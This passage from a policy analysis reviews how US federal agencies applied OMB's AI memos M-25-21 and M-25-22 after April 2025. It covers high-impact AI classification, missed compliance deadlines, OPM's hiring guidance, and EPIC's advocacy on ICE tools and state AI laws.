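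The loss of the opt-out was limited because M-24-10 had required it only where practicable, had not required it for AI used solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes, and had let the Chief AI Officer waive it if it would impose undue hardship on the agency. Still, the option to choose a human was one of the features EPIC had praised in the draft. The duty to consult affected communities was also reduced to an option for users and the public to submit feedback "where appropriate".

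### The rules for buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI, so their contracts determine whether they can get the information they need to test it. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-18, set detailed terms for contracts involving rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. Vought replaced it with a much shorter memo that is stricter in a few places.

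Vought changed the rules on testing. Young had required agencies to run independent evaluations with their own data, but only for AI that affected rights or safety. Vought applied similar terms to AI contracts generally, and told agencies to test competing products before choosing one, as far as practicable. He dropped the requirement for vendors to supply the results of discrimination tests where appropriate. Young had also barred contracts from preventing agencies from disclosing test results. Vought's memo protects only "internally disclosing" them, so a vendor may now insist that the results be kept from the public.

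Young had also told agencies to require vendors, where practicable, to report serious AI failures within 72 hours or on a timescale suited to their severity. M-25-22 omits this requirement. It also omits her requirements for general-purpose generative AI, such as labels on realistic AI-made images and documentation of red-team tests.

Vought's memo largely kept Young's protections for government data. Both memos call for contracts that permanently prohibit vendors from using agency data to train commercial AI, though Vought's covers only non-public data and allows such use if the agency consents. Both also include measures to prevent vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too expensive. Vought's memo kept Young's provisions on moving data and models to a new supplier and added steps for the end of a contract.

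BSA objected to performance standards for new versions, but Vought continued to encourage agencies to require them. Young had only told agencies to consider them.

The main addition is a policy to "buy American" and to maximize the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States". Vought did not define either phrase, set a quota or say how much more an agency should pay for an American product, so it is hard to tell what the policy requires. His memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after 3 April 2025, and to existing contracts only when agencies renew or extend them after that point. Young had required agencies to bring existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into compliance by December 2024.

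### Continuity or a new direction?

The White House presented the memos as both a change and a continuation. In its fact sheet, reposted as the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, it said that they "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration" and that M-25-21 maintains "strong protections" for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Brookings saw the memos as a sign of continuity in federal AI policy.

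Brookings describes the procedures more accurately. An official who had spent 2024 setting up an inventory, a waiver process and impact assessments could keep nearly all of that work. The White House's "fundamental" shift is clearer in the memos' tone and in OMB's instruction that Chief AI Officers "champion" their agency's AI goals, though Biden's OMB had already made them responsible for promoting AI.

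The claim about strong protections is harder to accept for civil rights, where OMB removed the most specific duties. Whether it holds for the other protections depends on how agencies read "principal basis". An agency that reads the phrase broadly will apply most of the old practices to most of the same systems, but one that reads it narrowly can exclude a tool like Insight and may not have to explain why.

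## Have the remaining safeguards worked since April 2025?

Agencies have applied M-25-21 unevenly. Some implemented the minimum practices for their high-impact AI by the deadline of 3 April 2026, and a few switched systems off. Others missed the deadline, in one case by months, or decided that their systems weren't high-impact after all.

### Plans and guidance

Agencies had until 30 September 2025 to publish new compliance plans and AI strategies. FedScoop found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies. EPIC had found 31 plans a year earlier, but the two searches may not have covered the same agencies, so the lower figure doesn't prove a decline.

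Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared four agencies' processes for the Federation of American Scientists. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had set up formal procedures for waivers, but neither disclosed whether it had granted any. The Labor Department expected to grant none. So did a small agency that supervises offenders, which was still writing its procedure. Langevin concluded that safeguards would come to depend on an agency's staff and money instead of on how risky its AI was. Four agencies are a small sample, and a plan is only a promise, but her worry about small agencies turned out to be reasonable. (She also thought M-25-21 had loosened the test for waivers. The phrase she relied on, "unacceptable impediment", was already in M-24-10.)

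OMB's guidance also has gaps. In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) convened 12 experts, who identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares OMB's guidance with the ten challenges that OMB could reasonably be expected to address. OMB had given direction on two: improving workforce skills, and speeding up the adoption of AI with privacy protections. It had not fully addressed the other eight, and had not told agencies which known privacy risks to consider when writing their policies.

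GAO recommended that OMB fill these gaps by issuing new guidance or helping agencies share what they had learned. OMB did not comment on the draft report. GAO assessed only documents and did not test whether agencies had exposed anyone's data. It rated the guidance in force in January 2026, not M-24-10, so its findings can't show that the revision created the gaps.

### How agencies classified their AI

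Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, compared with 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses in 2024. The share of all listed uses in these categories fell from 16.5 percent in 2024 to 12.3 percent in 2025. The Chief Information Officers Council's figure of 227 covered only the rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses that agencies had identified by mid-December 2024.

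Part of that fall comes from better reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent.

Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the two years, which is a better comparison. Of those that agencies had labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 were still high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Another eight had no such label in 2024 but were high-impact in 2025. The 32 that lost the label included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them tools that help FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The new test therefore removed safeguards from some existing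 systems, but most kept their label.

The matched uses can't show how agencies treated new systems. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but that they had decided were not, many of them at Homeland Security. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* counted 46 in the department's January 2026 inventory, nearly as many as the 51 the department accepted as high-impact.

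One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps deportation officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) extract information from records such as warrants. Homeland Security argued that ELITE produces only standardized addresses, and that these are not a principal basis for any significant decision. That is a plausible reading of M-25-21, since an address doesn't justify an arrest. But an address can determine whose door officers knock on, so Homeland Security would find it much harder to deny that the addresses "significantly influence" what officers do, which was the old test for listed uses.

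Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. But that test would also cover many harmless search tools.

### The April 2026 deadline

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance. The table gives the main results from the agencies' answers and updated inventories.

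| Agency | Position soon after 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but listed monitoring as unfinished and had not completed an independent review |
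| State | Retired one use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled one use as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| GSA | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not answer |

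These results don't give a government-wide compliance rate, but Veterans Affairs matters most because it has most of the government's high-impact uses. It reported that it had complied, though Friedler noted that its 2025 inventory gave less detail about risk management than the previous one. Some of the relabeling also looks reasonable, since the Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, and ordinary office software doesn't seem to need an appeals process.

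Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about managing risks. The figure comes from the inventories for 2025, and agencies had until April 2026 to document the practices, so it is better evidence of how unprepared they were than of how many broke the rule. Some agencies may also have done the work without recording it in the inventory.

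Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a document search tool at Los Alamos, though the department had oddly labeled the tool as not high-impact. M-25-21 made no provision for extensions. EPIC predicted in 2023 that agencies would get around the practices through waivers and narrow classification, and so far they have mostly used classification.

Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had filled in most of the risk management entries for its high-impact uses. But Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travelers without explanation and erased the safeguards it had listed. ICE had moved a license plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage,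 where the minimum practices apply only "where practicable".

The department also downgraded its use of the Consular Consolidated Database, which searches visa applicants' records and uses facial recognition to detect fraud. This is probably the State Department database that EPIC worried about in 2023. EPIC had expected the exemption for national security systems to be the problem, but Homeland Security instead argued that the search results were not a principal basis for any decision.

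Small agencies have struggled with more basic tasks. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026 and listed no high-impact AI. In September, its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying such AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inventory also omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The agency accepted all six recommendations, including one to create a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

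### The hiring memo

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave every agency an argument for not classifying common hiring tools as high-impact. OPM director Kupor (2026) advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* to adopt AI at every stage of hiring. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* justifies the advice by noting that hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies were being "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

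OMB's list in M-25-21 seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for determining the terms of federal employment, "including pre-employment screening", hiring and promotion. Kupor quoted this entry and accepted that it covers tools that screen résumés, recommend rejections or rank candidates. But he argued that an agency can overcome the presumption by showing that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. In OPM's view, it generally isn't if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because the official's own review justifies the decision.

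Suppose 300 people apply for a job and a tool reports that 200 of them lack the required experience. The tool is high-impact if an official just approves its list, but not if the official checks each of the 200 applications and records a reason based on the application itself. Kupor said that a signature is not enough, and that an official who only restates the AI's reasons has not done an independent review.

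This is a sensible reading of "principal basis", and stricter than asking whether a human made the final decision. But an official who properly checks 200 rejections has done much of the work the tool was supposed to save. The tool can still help by pointing to the right page, but an agency trying to meet OPM's 80-day target will be tempted to check fewer files. In his conditions for résumé screening, Kupor confusingly told agencies to establish accuracy through sampling "sufficient to support the official's reliance", although the exemption depends on the official not relying mainly on the tool.

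Agencies may not have the staff for careful review either. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that an Agriculture Department IT official had described human oversight as untenable because of cuts. If that is true elsewhere, Kupor's conditions will often not be met, and agencies should then treat the tools as high-impact, though it's not obvious who would make them do so.

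Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that clear instructions were generally a positive step (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). His main concern was that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates could have a large effect on who gets the job without being subject to any of the minimum practices.

If an agency relies on Kupor's argument for a tool on OMB's list, M-25-21 still requires an official to notify the Chief AI Officer of that determination in writing. Kupor supplied model wording for the notice. His memo gives OPM's views, which it developed in consultation with OMB, but M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

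In January 2026, ICE began scoring applicants' résumés with a hiring tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4. It had already classified the tool as high-impact but had not finished testing it or assessing its impact. By July, ICE had retired the tool. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé screener sent ICE recruits to offices without training, but FedScoop could not establish whether that screener was the same tool.

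OPM also removed references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its hiring regulations, after the Justice Department called them unlawful in an opinion dated 9 June 2026. Employers have used the guidelines to check whether a hiring test screens out some racial or other groups at higher rates. M-25-21 doesn't require that check, so even an agency that treats its résumé screener as high-impact may never run it.

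### Which failures follow from the weaker rules?

Many of the failures since April 2025 would probably have happened under M-24-10. Agencies published incomplete plans in 2024 too. Just Security criticized Homeland Security's "narrow designation" of risky systems while M-24-10 was still in force. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that the health department listed only two high-impact uses among nearly 450, but the department had also reported few in its previous inventory. ICE began using its "Hurricane Score", which rates how likely an immigrant is to abscond, in 2019, kept using it under the Biden rules, and retired it in 2026.

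The downgrades that agencies justified by "principal basis" are the clearest effect of the new wording. Some of these systems might have fallen outside the requirements under M-24-10 too, since it used the same phrase in its definitions and let Chief AI Officers exempt listed uses. The inventories show a loss of required safeguards, but they don't show that the FBI, for instance, investigated anyone wrongly as a result.

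The extra year may have mattered more. ICE began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by face or fingerprint, in May 2025. By January 2026, ICE still had not completed an impact assessment, set up monitoring or created an appeals process. M-24-10 would have required ICE to have the practices in place, or obtain a waiver, before using the app. Under M-25-21, the general duty to stop using non-compliant AI did not take effect until April 2026.

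But M-25-21 also required an impact assessment before deployment, and ICE listed the app as deployed, not as a pilot. ICE therefore appears to have broken the weaker rule, so it might have ignored the stricter one too. The case shows poor enforcement at least as clearly as it shows harm from the delay.

None of these reviews links a particular injury to the change from one memo to the other. This is weak evidence that the change caused no injuries, because agencies no longer have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

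### Powerful models and state laws

Federal review of powerful models partly returned in 2026, through executive orders in June and September. Between the two, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that a new process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, but that many of its details were confidential. The public therefore can't readily compare it with the reports Biden required. Companies' participation in a review is voluntary unless a statute, such as the Defense Production Act that Biden used, allows the president to compel it.

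EPIC concentrated on the states. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) makes a complaint similar to the one from January, that Trump had alluded to the risks of AI and offered no solutions. EPIC did not object to national rules as such, and its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said that Congress could set a strong minimum standard and leave states free to go further.

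Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers this campaign to the end of November 2026. EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July EPIC made the same argument against the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement that federal regulation could override laws like Colorado's AI Act.

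Butler is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and funding conditions can still put pressure on a state. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

### EPIC on federal agencies

State laws are little help against a federal agency, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government. EPIC has continued to criticize agencies' AI directly, usually over particular systems and contracts.

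On 25 November 2025, EPIC (2025) and other groups wrote to Homeland Security's chief privacy officer about Mobile Fortify. EPIC cited reports that ICE could treat a facial match as definitive proof of someone's immigration status, even when other evidence contradicted it. The coalition wanted ICE to stop using facial recognition in the field. In 2023, EPIC had similarly wanted OMB to ban some kinds of facial recognition.

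EPIC also tried to influence the terms on which agencies buy AI. In April 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) sent GSA joint comments on a draft contract clause. EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* singles out a requirement that companies license their AI to the government for "all lawful purposes", which the groups feared would weaken limits on surveillance.

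GSA removed the licensing requirement from its next draft and added safeguards for privacy and government data. In August, EPIC (2026) welcomed those changes but asked GSA to drop its "unbiased AI principles", which it considered ill-defined. GSA issued the clause in late September (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The removal of the licensing requirement is a clearer success than EPIC had with M-25-21, although other groups had also pressed for it.

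In July 2026 EPIC's senior counsel, Jeramie Scott, said the health department appeared to be "in violation of the law" on AI inventories (EPIC, *A US agency listed an AI immigration tool online*, 2026). The Christian Science Monitor had reported that the department removed its public listing of an AI immigration tool after the newspaper asked about it. The Advancing American AI Act requires publication only as far as practicable, so the department may have a defense, but it would need to explain why publication stopped being practicable after the newspaper's inquiry.
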